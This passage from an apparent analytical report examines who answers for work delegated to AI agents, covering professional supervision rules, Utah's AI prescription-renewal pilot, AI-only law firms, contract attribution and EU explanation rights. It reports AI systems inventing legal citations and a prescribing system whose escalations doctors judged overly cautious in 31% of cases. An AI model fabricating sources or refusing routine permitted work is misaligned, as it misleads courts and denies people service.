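A firm also can't make its chief compliance officer answerable through the job title alone. FINRA regards that role as advisory. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA on Supervision* (2022) quotes a notice in which FINRA says it will look first to senior business managers and supervisors when supervision fails. FINRA will charge a compliance officer with failing to supervise only if the firm gave that person supervisory duties and the officer did not carry them out reasonably.

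### Answering for the decision and for the result

All these regimes expect a delegator to consider in advance whether the task is suitable to delegate and whether the other person can do it. None accepts "I gave it to someone else" as a complete answer. They differ more over who answers for the result, as the last column of the table shows.

| Regime | What the delegator or firm keeps | How much supervision | Who answers for the decision to delegate | Who answers for the result |
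|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nursing (ANA and NCSBN) | Clinical reasoning and nursing judgement | Monitor, be available, follow up with the patient | The nurse | The assistant for the task, the nurse for the patient's care overall |
| US law (American Bar Association) | Taking on clients, setting fees, giving legal opinions | Reasonable efforts, including a review of finished work | The supervising lawyer, and partners for the firm's procedures | The lawyer, to the client; to the licensing body only if the lawyer ordered, approved or knowingly tolerated misconduct |
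| English litigation (Court of Appeal, SRA) | Responsibility for the case | Anything from prior approval to sampling, depending on risk | The solicitor | The solicitor |
| US engineering (NSPE and state rules) | Responsible charge | Direct control from start to finish | The engineer | The engineer |
| US securities (FINRA) | The firm's final responsibility for supervision | A reasonably designed system with named supervisors | The firm, and the president or principal who delegated | The person who broke the rule; supervisors answer for their supervision |

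The rules probably differ partly because each body can discipline different people. Stockbrokers have to register, so FINRA can discipline the one who cheated and hold the supervisor responsible only for supervision. Paralegals don't have a law licence, which would be a reason to hold the lawyer responsible for everything a paralegal does. English litigation rules come close to that, but Rule 5.3 does not, so if a well-supervised paralegal deceives everyone, the licensing body may have nobody to discipline. The client could still sue, and the paralegal could still lose their job.

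The differences would matter in Dana's case even without software. Suppose she had asked Jonas, a junior buyer, to order the parts from an approved supplier. Jonas asked an outside agency for a name, the agency used the old list, and he ordered from supplier 417.

Under a rule like the American lawyers', Dana would mainly have to show that she had told Jonas where to find the current list and had looked at some of his earlier orders. If she had done both, the licensing body would probably take no further action. Under the English rule, she would remain responsible for the order and would have to account for the choice of supplier as well as her choice of Jonas. Under the engineering rule, she would need to have directed how he selected suppliers, so a glance at the finished order would not be enough. Under FINRA's rule, the head of purchasing might have little to answer for if it was reasonable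 to put Dana in charge, unless earlier bad orders had given reason to doubt her supervision.

The nursing guidelines would have stopped Jonas earlier, because someone who accepts a delegated task may not delegate it again. He would have had to go back to Dana, who could have asked the agency where its list came from. The SRA is more flexible about chains of delegation. In one of its examples, a solicitor supervises three legal executives, who manage five paralegals. The solicitor decides what each person may do, writes the templates and reviews figures on everyone's cases. Under that model, Jonas could have used the agency, but only if Dana had allowed for it and had a way to check its work.

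## Do those rules work when the delegate is an AI agent?

A regulator questioning Dana about Jonas, the junior buyer, would ask whether he was competent, whether the task was suitable to delegate, whether her instructions were clear, and how closely she supervised him. The same questions make sense if she delegated to the purchasing agent. Some are easier to answer for software than for a person, but others depend on assumptions about the delegate that aren't true of an agent.

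The most detailed test so far is in Utah. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled patients' requests to renew prescriptions for common medicines, such as blood pressure tablets. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the system asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

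### Competence at one task and the next

A nurse must know that an assistant is competent in a procedure before delegating it. In people, competence at one task is decent evidence of competence at similar ones. If Jonas orders valves well, he can probably order seals. The same inference is risky with AI models, which can fail at a task that looks almost identical to one they do well. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, almost eliminated one model's error by renaming two labels in the code.

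Utah's revised test takes account of this. The original agreement required doctors to check renewals for the first 250 patients before those renewals reached a pharmacy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can move to lighter checks.

Suppose doctors check n renewals and find no serious errors. The highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

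(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives a p of roughly 3/n. For 250 renewals, that is 1.2%. If the 250 were spread evenly over ten groups of medicines, each group would have only 25, and the true error rate in any one group could be as high as 11%. Even 1.2% would mean 12 serious errors a day in a system that handled 1,000 renewals a day. A family doctor with the same error rate would harm far fewer people.

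The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. Because only disputed cases got a second opinion, it could raise the approval figure but not lower it. The sample was small and the doctors were Doctronic's own, although the state has begun an independent review.

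An agent's competence is easier to establish than a person's in one respect. Marco's team could test the purchasing agent on a thousand invented orders, including hundreds that involved removed suppliers, before it spent any money, whereas Jonas would not tolerate such a test. But the results would apply only to the version tested, and a provider can replace the underlying model overnight. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, has therefore described tracking which model version a firm used and when as part of proper monitoring, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

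### Whether the task is routine

The American nursing guidelines let nurses delegate procedures but not judgement, and the main dispute in Utah is whether renewing a prescription is a procedure or a judgement. Doctronic's proposal describes renewals for chronic conditions as largely routine and notes that clinicians often grant them without contact with the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started, disagreed. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", and recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They feared that patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

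The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the system had to escalate any case that was complex, contained conflicting information or fell outside the guidelines.

Both sides may be right about different patients. Someone who has taken the same dose for ten years with stable test results needs little judgement from anyone, but somebody has to notice when that stops being true. Utah lists in advance the signs that should send a case to a doctor, which works for problems people have foreseen. The purchasing agent also had limits set in advance, but they didn't help when the supplier list was out of date.

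### Instructions and the freedom to refuse

Jonas would understand without being told that "approved suppliers only" means suppliers approved on the day of the order, but an agent may not. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) reports FINRA's January 2026 observation that agents lack human judgement and tacit knowledge. An instruction can therefore be clear enough for a junior buyer but too vague for an agent.

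Doctronic's system can pass a case to a doctor, just as a nursing assistant can turn down a task, and it did so in 28% of cases during the first five months. Reviewing doctors considered 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

That may be a sensible correction, but it also shows how an agent differs from a human assistant. An assistant can still say no when an employer presses them to refuse less often, whereas whoever sets an agent's threshold decides how often it refuses. The Utah office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing from escalating fewer cases. Even so, a renewal service that sends more than a quarter of its customers to a doctor is probably harder to sell.

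The duty to report back is easier to apply to an AI agent, as long as the report doesn't depend on the agent's own account. If Jonas told Dana that he had checked the supplier register, she could reasonably believe him until she had reason not to. She would do better to check the register's own access log if the purchasing agent reported the same thing.

### One supervisor and thousands of actions

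The SRA lets solicitors supervise low-risk work by checking a sample of it. Utah plans to do the same with Doctronic, but only after two stricter phases.

| Phase | Renewals covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 in each group of medicines | Every renewal, before it reaches a pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later renewals | 5–10% each month |

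A company would want to reach the third phase because it saves doctors time. If each review takes two minutes, a doctor would need more than 33 hours to review 1,000 renewals, but less than two hours to review a 5% sample.

But a sample can easily miss a rare error. If doctors review a random share s of all renewals, and k of the renewals are bad, the chance that at least one bad renewal is in the sample is

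1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A doctor who checks a 5% sample of renewals has a 5% chance of catching a single bad one. The chance of catching at least one reaches 95% only when there are 59 bad renewals, or 29 with a 10% sample. These figures assume that the doctor recognises every bad renewal in the sample, but people who review many similar cases tend to stop reading closely.

Sampling is therefore good at finding recurring faults. Agents' faults often recur, since many copies of the same model working from the same outdated list are likely to make the same mistake. In this respect an agent may be easier to supervise than ten paralegals who each have their own bad habits. But sampling does little to protect the first patient a fault affects, and it would probably have missed the 02:14 order.

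An automatic check is better than either kind of human review for rules that someone can write down exactly, because it covers every order with almost no effort. Dana could then have spent her time on the orders that needed judgement.

### A delegate that nobody can punish

Some professions, such as nursing and stockbroking, divide responsibility between the person who delegates and the person who does the work. If an AI agent replaces a trader and the supervisor can show that they supervised it reasonably, the firm may still have to pay, but no individual answers for the trade.

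The English litigation rules avoid this problem because the solicitor is responsible for the whole case, whether a paralegal or an agent does the work. American engineers also keep responsibility for the work, but an engineer who only checked an agent's finished drawings could not lawfully seal them.

The threat of punishment also gives people a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. Jonas might check the register twice because he wants to keep his job. How careful the agent is depends on its training, its instructions and the software around it, so any incentive has to act on the companies that build and use it. Those companies can correct an instruction for every copy of the agent at once, whereas a manager who reprimands Jonas won't improve the next junior buyer.

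### Lawyers who rely on AI output

The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, its main guidance on generative AI, on 29 July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* explains that the opinion applies the existing model rules, including Rule 5.3 on supervising people who aren't lawyers. The rule's title refers to nonlawyer "assistance", a word that fits software as well as people, and the lawyer must answer for the work. *What do the ethics rules require of a lawyer*, a summary by the software vendor Ezel, adds that lawyers must review AI-generated citations and analysis before filing them, and that even an unintentional misstatement to a court can count as misrepresentation.

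In practice, the standard is stricter for a lawyer who uses a chatbot than for one who supervises a paralegal. A lawyer may be innocent of a paralegal's misconduct. When a chatbot invents a case, a licensing body has no other person's misconduct to separate from the lawyer's, so it will look at what the lawyer filed.

Two early cases show how this works. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief. A colleague signed it without checking the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), a lawyer filed cases invented by ChatGPT and blamed a legal intern when a judge asked about them. Colorado's presiding disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day. He had to serve 90 days, and the rest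 was stayed while he was on probation.

Both penalties were partly for what the lawyers did after the error was discovered, so they don't establish how severely a lawyer would be punished for an honest mistake. They do make it clear that lawyers can't excuse an error by blaming the software.

Opinion 512 fits a chatbot that drafts text for a lawyer to read, but it fits less well when an agent files documents or emails opponents by itself, because the lawyer may have no draft to review. The opinion says the American Bar Association will probably need to update its guidance as the tools develop, according to 2Civility, a website on legal professionalism.

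### A law firm built around an AI system

England went further in 2025, when the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose only service comes from an AI system. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the firm's founders are Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, and a quantum physicist.

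The SRA authorised the firm rather than licensing the software as a solicitor. Named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must have insurance. The system can't propose case law, where the risk of it inventing cases is high, and according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*, the firm doesn't advise clients on whether they have a good case. So the SRA and the firm dealt with the problem of judgement by not giving the system some of the hardest judgements to make.

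Garfield takes a step only when the client approves it. This helps prevent claims against the wrong customer, but it can't replace a solicitor's review. A plumber who is owed £3,000 can confirm the amount, but probably can't tell whether the claim form is legally sound. The SRA required closer oversight during the launch phase, but did not say in its announcement that a solicitor must check every document indefinitely.

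The Court of Appeal's later decision in Mazur has made this kind of arrangement easier to defend. But the decision concerned employees, and no court has yet applied its reasoning to a system that handles most of a claim itself.

### What FINRA expects of brokers

FINRA has so far raised more questions about AI for brokerage firms than it has written rules. Its existing supervision and record-keeping requirements apply to generative AI, and a firm remains responsible for having a reasonable supervisory system. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned against a "set-it-and-forget-it" approach. DLA Piper (2025) infers from the report that FINRA expects at least some human oversight when firms use generative AI in supervision.

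FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms using agents consider where to involve a person, how to track an agent's decisions and how to restrict what it can do. FINRA has not listed actions that a person must always approve. Its concerns would be familiar to the head of purchasing. They include agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

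FINRA's follow-up of 27 January 2026, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes the kinds of agent in use, including some that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades. FINRA asked firms for feedback to inform future guidance. Until FINRA issues any, a firm has to decide for itself how much human review of a trading agent is reasonable, and may find out only after something goes wrong whether FINRA agrees.

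### Whose licence is on the prescription

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a licensed practitioner authorises every prescription renewal and can therefore justify it. In the later phases, the system may send renewals straight to the pharmacist, but each still goes out under the name and licence of a doctor who may never have seen it. The company must have malpractice cover or insure itself, and a patient who is harmed can sue as before. The Utah office says the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

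That is hard to reconcile with the agreement. In it, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules, including those on unprofessional conduct, against a doctor who relies on the system, serves only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient. The office has since listed changes to the contract, but this clause is not among them.

The waiver probably has little effect in phase one, because a doctor who reviews a renewal does more than lend a name to it. It would matter most in phase three, when doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals. A court could still require the doctor or the company to account for a prescription, but the licensing division would have given up most of its power to discipline the doctor over it. English law takes nearly the opposite approach to litigation, because an employee who runs a case alone doesn't become authorized to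 do so by using a solicitor's name.

It is also unclear how courts would rule. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello explains that courts have not settled liability for medical AI, mainly because very few people have brought such cases.

Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* on 4 November 2026 that the pilot was still in phase one. Its original term ended in October, so the state has presumably extended it. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office.

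Utah has moved beyond renewals by authorising Nolla Health's system to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. At first, two doctors must approve every prescription. To qualify for lighter review, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and miss none of the warning signs that require it to stop. Mello had warned that permission for one use of AI in healthcare tends to lead quickly to permission for others.

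### Licensing the professional or the system

One position is that existing duties are enough because a licensed person always answers for what the AI does. Clients and patients know whom to ask, the professional has a strong reason not to trust a system they don't understand, and no new law is needed. The American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* sets out the association's policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as on reaching an answer.

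The opposing view is that a licence can't serve this purpose when its holder sees only a fraction of the decisions. In Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the physician Eric Bressman argues that Utah has in effect given a non-human a medical licence, "whether or not we want to call it that". He and others don't oppose AI prescribing, but they want systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

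Several proposals would make the new authorisation explicit. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it (ABC News, *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs*, 2025). The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists physician licensure for AI as one long-term option, with a "digital residency" under state monitoring.

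A model law from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would license the company instead. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the 25 September version, which would let a company hold a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions this year, but neither state passed one.

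Licensing the company would give the regulator something it can question, fine and shut down, which is more than it could do to the software. The weakness is that the company, unlike a doctor, would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement if the state didn't decide within 90 days.

Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the FDA, rejects the comparison with doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports that he regards an agent as "a technology product sold for profit" that can affect more people in a day than any clinician. Regulators should therefore check the company's claims independently and control the conditions of use. An agent might deserve trust to adjust blood pressure medicine on a doctor's recommendation, but not if anyone could use it without a doctor. This argument is persuasive, but it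 depends on a product regulator that is willing to act, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah.

The case for relying on existing duties is strong when a professional examines each piece of work before it takes effect, as a lawyer can with a brief, but much weaker when the professional reviews one case in twenty. Utah's waiver is evidence of this, because the state would have had less reason to protect named prescribers from discipline if their ordinary duties had fitted the arrangement. For work that no person will review, it makes more sense to authorise a specific system for a specific task, and to withdraw that permission when the model changes or the results get worse. The doctor or solicitor who chose to use the system should still have to defend that choice.

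## To whom is an explanation owed, and how much must they be told?

A patient, an insurer and a licensing body could each ask a doctor about the same AI-issued prescription, and the law would entitle them to different answers. Similarly, in the case of the 02:14 order, Supplier 417 wants its 14,200 euros, the head of purchasing wants to know what went wrong, and a judge would want only the facts that settle the case. Those who must answer may also have good reasons to withhold some details, such as a trade secret or an employee's name.

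### What the principal can demand

The principal has the broadest claim to an explanation. In most legal systems, anyone who acts for someone else, such as a broker or an estate agent, must report what they have done and account for the money. An AI agent can't owe this duty because it isn't a legal person, so the pump maker must question people and companies instead. Dana answers to it under her employment contract, and the head of purchasing can ask her what happened and why she thought the arrangement was acceptable. The agent's provider and the search vendor owe the pump maker only the explanations that their contracts and the general law require.

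The vendor may have to tell the pump maker very little. If the vendor's contract doesn't mention logs, the pump maker may have to sue to get the 02:09 entry, which shows that the sub-agent searched version 87 of the supplier list. A company should therefore agree in advance which records the other side will keep and how quickly it will hand them over.

Someone who uses a personal agent at home has less power to negotiate. In the EU, they can at least use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to demand a copy of the personal data the provider holds about them.

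### Whose contract is it?

Supplier 417 received an order that no human had read. It needs to know whether it has a contract, and with whom.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, as the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* puts it. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

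Section 9 covers the second point. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, and the drafters counted what a person's software does as the person's own act. One of their examples is a computer programmed to order goods in response to stock levels, which is close to what Dana's agent does. They assumed that such software would stay within its programming, but noted that artificial intelligence might change this one day and left the courts to deal with it.

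The Act also lets an individual withdraw from an order they mistyped while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. They must give prompt notice, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule wouldn't help the pump maker, because the mistake came from its own side's software, and the Act leaves that kind of error to the general law of mistake.

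The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, deals with attribution more directly, though it has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. If they haven't, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

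Dana, the pump maker and the agent's provider are all connected to the order. In its guide to the model law, UNCITRAL looks for the person with the strongest link, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These factors point to the pump maker. Dana used the agent on the company's behalf, and the model law leaves it to ordinary agency law to determine whether her use binds her employer. The model law also does not affect any claim the pump maker has against the provider.

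Attribution is not the same as liability. It connects the order to a person rather than to the software, and other law then determines whether that person must pay. An optional provision, Article 8, covers one way of avoiding the consequences. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party didn't expect it

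Both conditions might hold if the agent had ordered 14,000 valves instead of 140, from a supplier who knew that the pump maker never bought more than 200. They probably don't hold for the 02:14 order. Even if the company had told supplier 417 on Tuesday that it was off the list, a buyer could reasonably expect an order based on an outdated list sooner or later.

None of these rules entitles the supplier to know why the agent chose it. UNCITRAL considered a duty to disclose information, such as operation logs or the fact that a person is dealing with an automated system, but left such duties to other law. That seems right for an ordinary sale, since suppliers have never had a right to know why a human buyer picked them. If the pump maker wants to rely on a defect in the parts, it does owe supplier 417 an explanation of the defect, though not of the agent's actions. Under the UN convention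 on international sales, a buyer must tell the seller what is wrong with the goods within a reasonable time.

Businesses that want more explanation can require it in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. Their May draft is a working document that the institute has not yet adopted.

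### A company that blamed its chatbot

The best-known case on attribution is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page on the airline's website where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt's application and later argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot.

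The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

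The decision is a limited precedent. It concerned negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot can make a contract. It also did not come from a court, as Business Law Today notes. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the precedent works for discrete consumer disputes but not for failures spread across several systems. On that view, supplier 417's claim for its money would be easy to handle, while the pump maker's claim against the search vendor would be much harder.

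Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and the tribunal didn't need to know to decide who was responsible. But withholding evidence can count against a party. The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of 380 dollars per flight.

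### The person affected by a decision

A rejected job applicant has no contract to enforce and may not know that software was involved. The EU AI Act addresses this with a right to an explanation. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the person can claim it if all of the following are true:

- a deployer made a decision about them on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, leaving aside systems for critical infrastructure
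- the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way
- they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. An employer still owes this explanation when a manager approves the agent's shortlist, because the decision need only be based on the system's output. Supplier 417 could not use the right, because buying pump parts is not on the list.

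It is unclear whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems but did not amend Article 86. According to the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the chapter containing Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027. A rejected applicant could argue that it is enough for Annex III to list hiring systems. An employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The employer's reading seems more natural, though it would mean that almost nobody can use a right that has formally taken effect.

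An exemption for older systems may matter more in the long run. The Act will apply to a high-risk system in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030, but a private employer that started using a screening agent in 2026 and never significantly redesigned it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. How often agents lose the exemption could depend on whether replacing their language model counts as a significant change.

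### What counts as an explanation

The delay does not affect an older right under the GDPR. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in its February 2025 ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

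The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in a form she could understand. The agency might meet this duty by telling her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, but not by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail.

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 300 points, adds 40 for each year at the same address, takes off 90 for each missed payment, and accepts anyone with at least 400. An applicant with three years at her address and one missed payment would have

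300 + (3 × 40) − 90 = 330

and be turned down. Without the missed payment she would have had 420. That one fact tells her what to dispute or put right, whereas a real formula with hundreds of terms might tell her nothing.

The words "actually applied" make the standard demanding for AI agents. If an agent rejected a job applicant, the employer could not offer reasons that a manager found only afterwards, however respectable, or safely pass on the agent's own account. Rerunning the agent with one detail changed would be much better evidence of why it made the decision, and is close to the kind of explanation the court had in mind.

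The court also ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. This arrangement is sensible for agents too, because someone independent can examine a model's instructions or logs without publishing them.

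Under the GDPR, people can usually contest a solely automated decision and demand that a human review it. This comes closer to a right to a justification than anything in Article 86 of the EU AI Act, under which a deployer could explain a bad decision clearly and leave it in place.

### The regulator

A regulator can demand much more than an affected person can, and can do so before anyone has proved harm. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. OpenAI's Dots would probably qualify. The pump maker's agent would qualify only if the same company, or group of companies, had built both the agent and its model. Even then, the Office would supervise that company rather than the pump maker.

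The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system and to explain that system. During an inspection, it can question staff and record their answers. It can also order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary, which is useful when an agent's records might otherwise disappear after six months. A company need not answer a simple request for information, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer, and each day of delay can cost it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

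The delay to the high-risk rules leaves these powers in place, but the Office has fewer duties to enforce until December 2027. It may use what it learns through these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not pass a company's logs to supplier 417 to help with a claim for payment. Licensing bodies have separate powers over their own members.

### What a court can order

A court can require far more detail than a counterparty could get by asking, but only about matters relevant to the case. American courts let each side demand a broad range of relevant documents before trial. In many European countries, a party has to identify the documents it wants fairly precisely, which can be impossible for someone who has never seen the other side's systems.

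The EU's new Product Liability Directive reduces this problem for injured people. It takes effect through national laws and covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require that evidence in an easily understood form, and it must protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The claimant may also have to disclose evidence if the defendant shows a need for it.

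Suppose the parts from supplier 417 had passed inspection, and a pump containing them later burst and flooded someone's home. The homeowner could sue the pump maker and ask for its test results, and perhaps for the purchasing records if they helped show that the part was faulty. If the company had deleted those records, it might have to prove that the pump was sound.

The directive wouldn't help in the dispute over the 02:14 order. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, not a company's financial loss. A separate AI Liability Directive would have added disclosure rules for claims that someone was at fault in using a high-risk system. But Medsker and Virmani point out that the EU has withdrawn it, so disclosure in those claims still depends on each country's ordinary procedure.

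### California's rule on autonomous action

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted.

The bar on arguing that the agent acted by itself is narrow because the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways neither developers nor deployers can foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply the usual tests. So a company may still use much the same facts to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

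The defenses differ in what the company has to show. Foreseeability depends on what people knew and how they tested the system, so the company has to answer questions about its own conduct. If the pump maker were sued in California, it would need the sub-agent's records to prove that the vendor's outdated list was to blame. AB 316 creates no right to an explanation, but it gives defendants a strong reason to be able to provide one.

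### What an agent can reveal about its user

Records detailed enough to satisfy a court also contain a lot of information about the people behind the agents. Flanagan accepts that working out liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, but asks what else identifying it would expose.

Her example is a person who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Someone who saw that instruction would learn about the person's health, budget and plans to leave their job, much more than they would learn from a list of the airline websites the person had visited. Agents also help people find affordable housing or use websites despite a disability. If every service saw the same identifier for a person's agent, or could connect the identifiers of that person's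 several agents, they could combine what they knew into a detailed picture of the person's life.

Advertisers and data brokers already track people across the web, but agents also expose the reason for each visit, the limits the person set, and the decisions they were willing to hand over. Businesses have a motive to collect this information because, as Flanagan observes, an agent that compares prices and buys what its user needs, without the user seeing any advertisements, threatens some companies' income.

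The objection conflicts with good record-keeping. The workflow identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz want in every record would let an investigator match logs from several companies, but it would also let the companies match each other's logs. One compromise would be to use a new identifier whenever a task passes from one company to another, with each company keeping a private note of which two identifiers belong together. An investigator with access to those notes could still follow the task from start to finish.

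Flanagan argues that different problems require different information, not that agents should be anonymous. A service that wants to block malicious traffic may not need to know who the user is, and an agent can often show that it has permission to do something without revealing who gave it.

### Three ways to disclose less

The simplest remedy is to show each service only part of the delegation chain. In one established method, the issuer of a credential signs a list of fingerprints instead of the facts. Each fingerprint is calculated from one fact and a long random number. To reveal a fact, the agent sends the fact and its random number to the service, which recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signed list. The purchasing agent could reveal "pump maker" this way and keep "Dana" hidden. The random number prevents a supplier from finding the hidden name by calculating the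 fingerprint of every employee's name until one matches.

Partial disclosure hides facts but doesn't necessarily prevent tracking. If the agent shows the same signed list to ten services, they can recognise the list and link the visits, even if none of them learns a name. To prevent this, the issuer would have to supply a fresh list each time. Also, if a service later needs a fact that was withheld, it won't have it unless it can find out from someone else.

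Pseudonyms that a court can open address this weakness. An authorisation server can calculate a different identifier for each service:

identifier = H(secret key, person, service)

H is a hash function, as in a tamper-evident log. Supplier 417 might know Dana as "buyer-7f3" and supplier 352 as "buyer-c19". Each could recognise her when she returned, but they couldn't tell from the identifiers that they shared a customer. In a dispute, a court could order whoever held the key to reveal her name. A car's number plate works similarly, except that every camera sees the same plate.

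Privacy then depends on who holds the key. If the pump maker holds it, supplier 417 has to trust a possible opponent in court to keep it safe. If an outside company holds keys for millions of people, it could link all of their activities, and so could a thief or an overreaching government that obtained the keys. A court order may also have little force in another country. And a pseudonym doesn't conceal a person's identity if the purchase order contains their home address.

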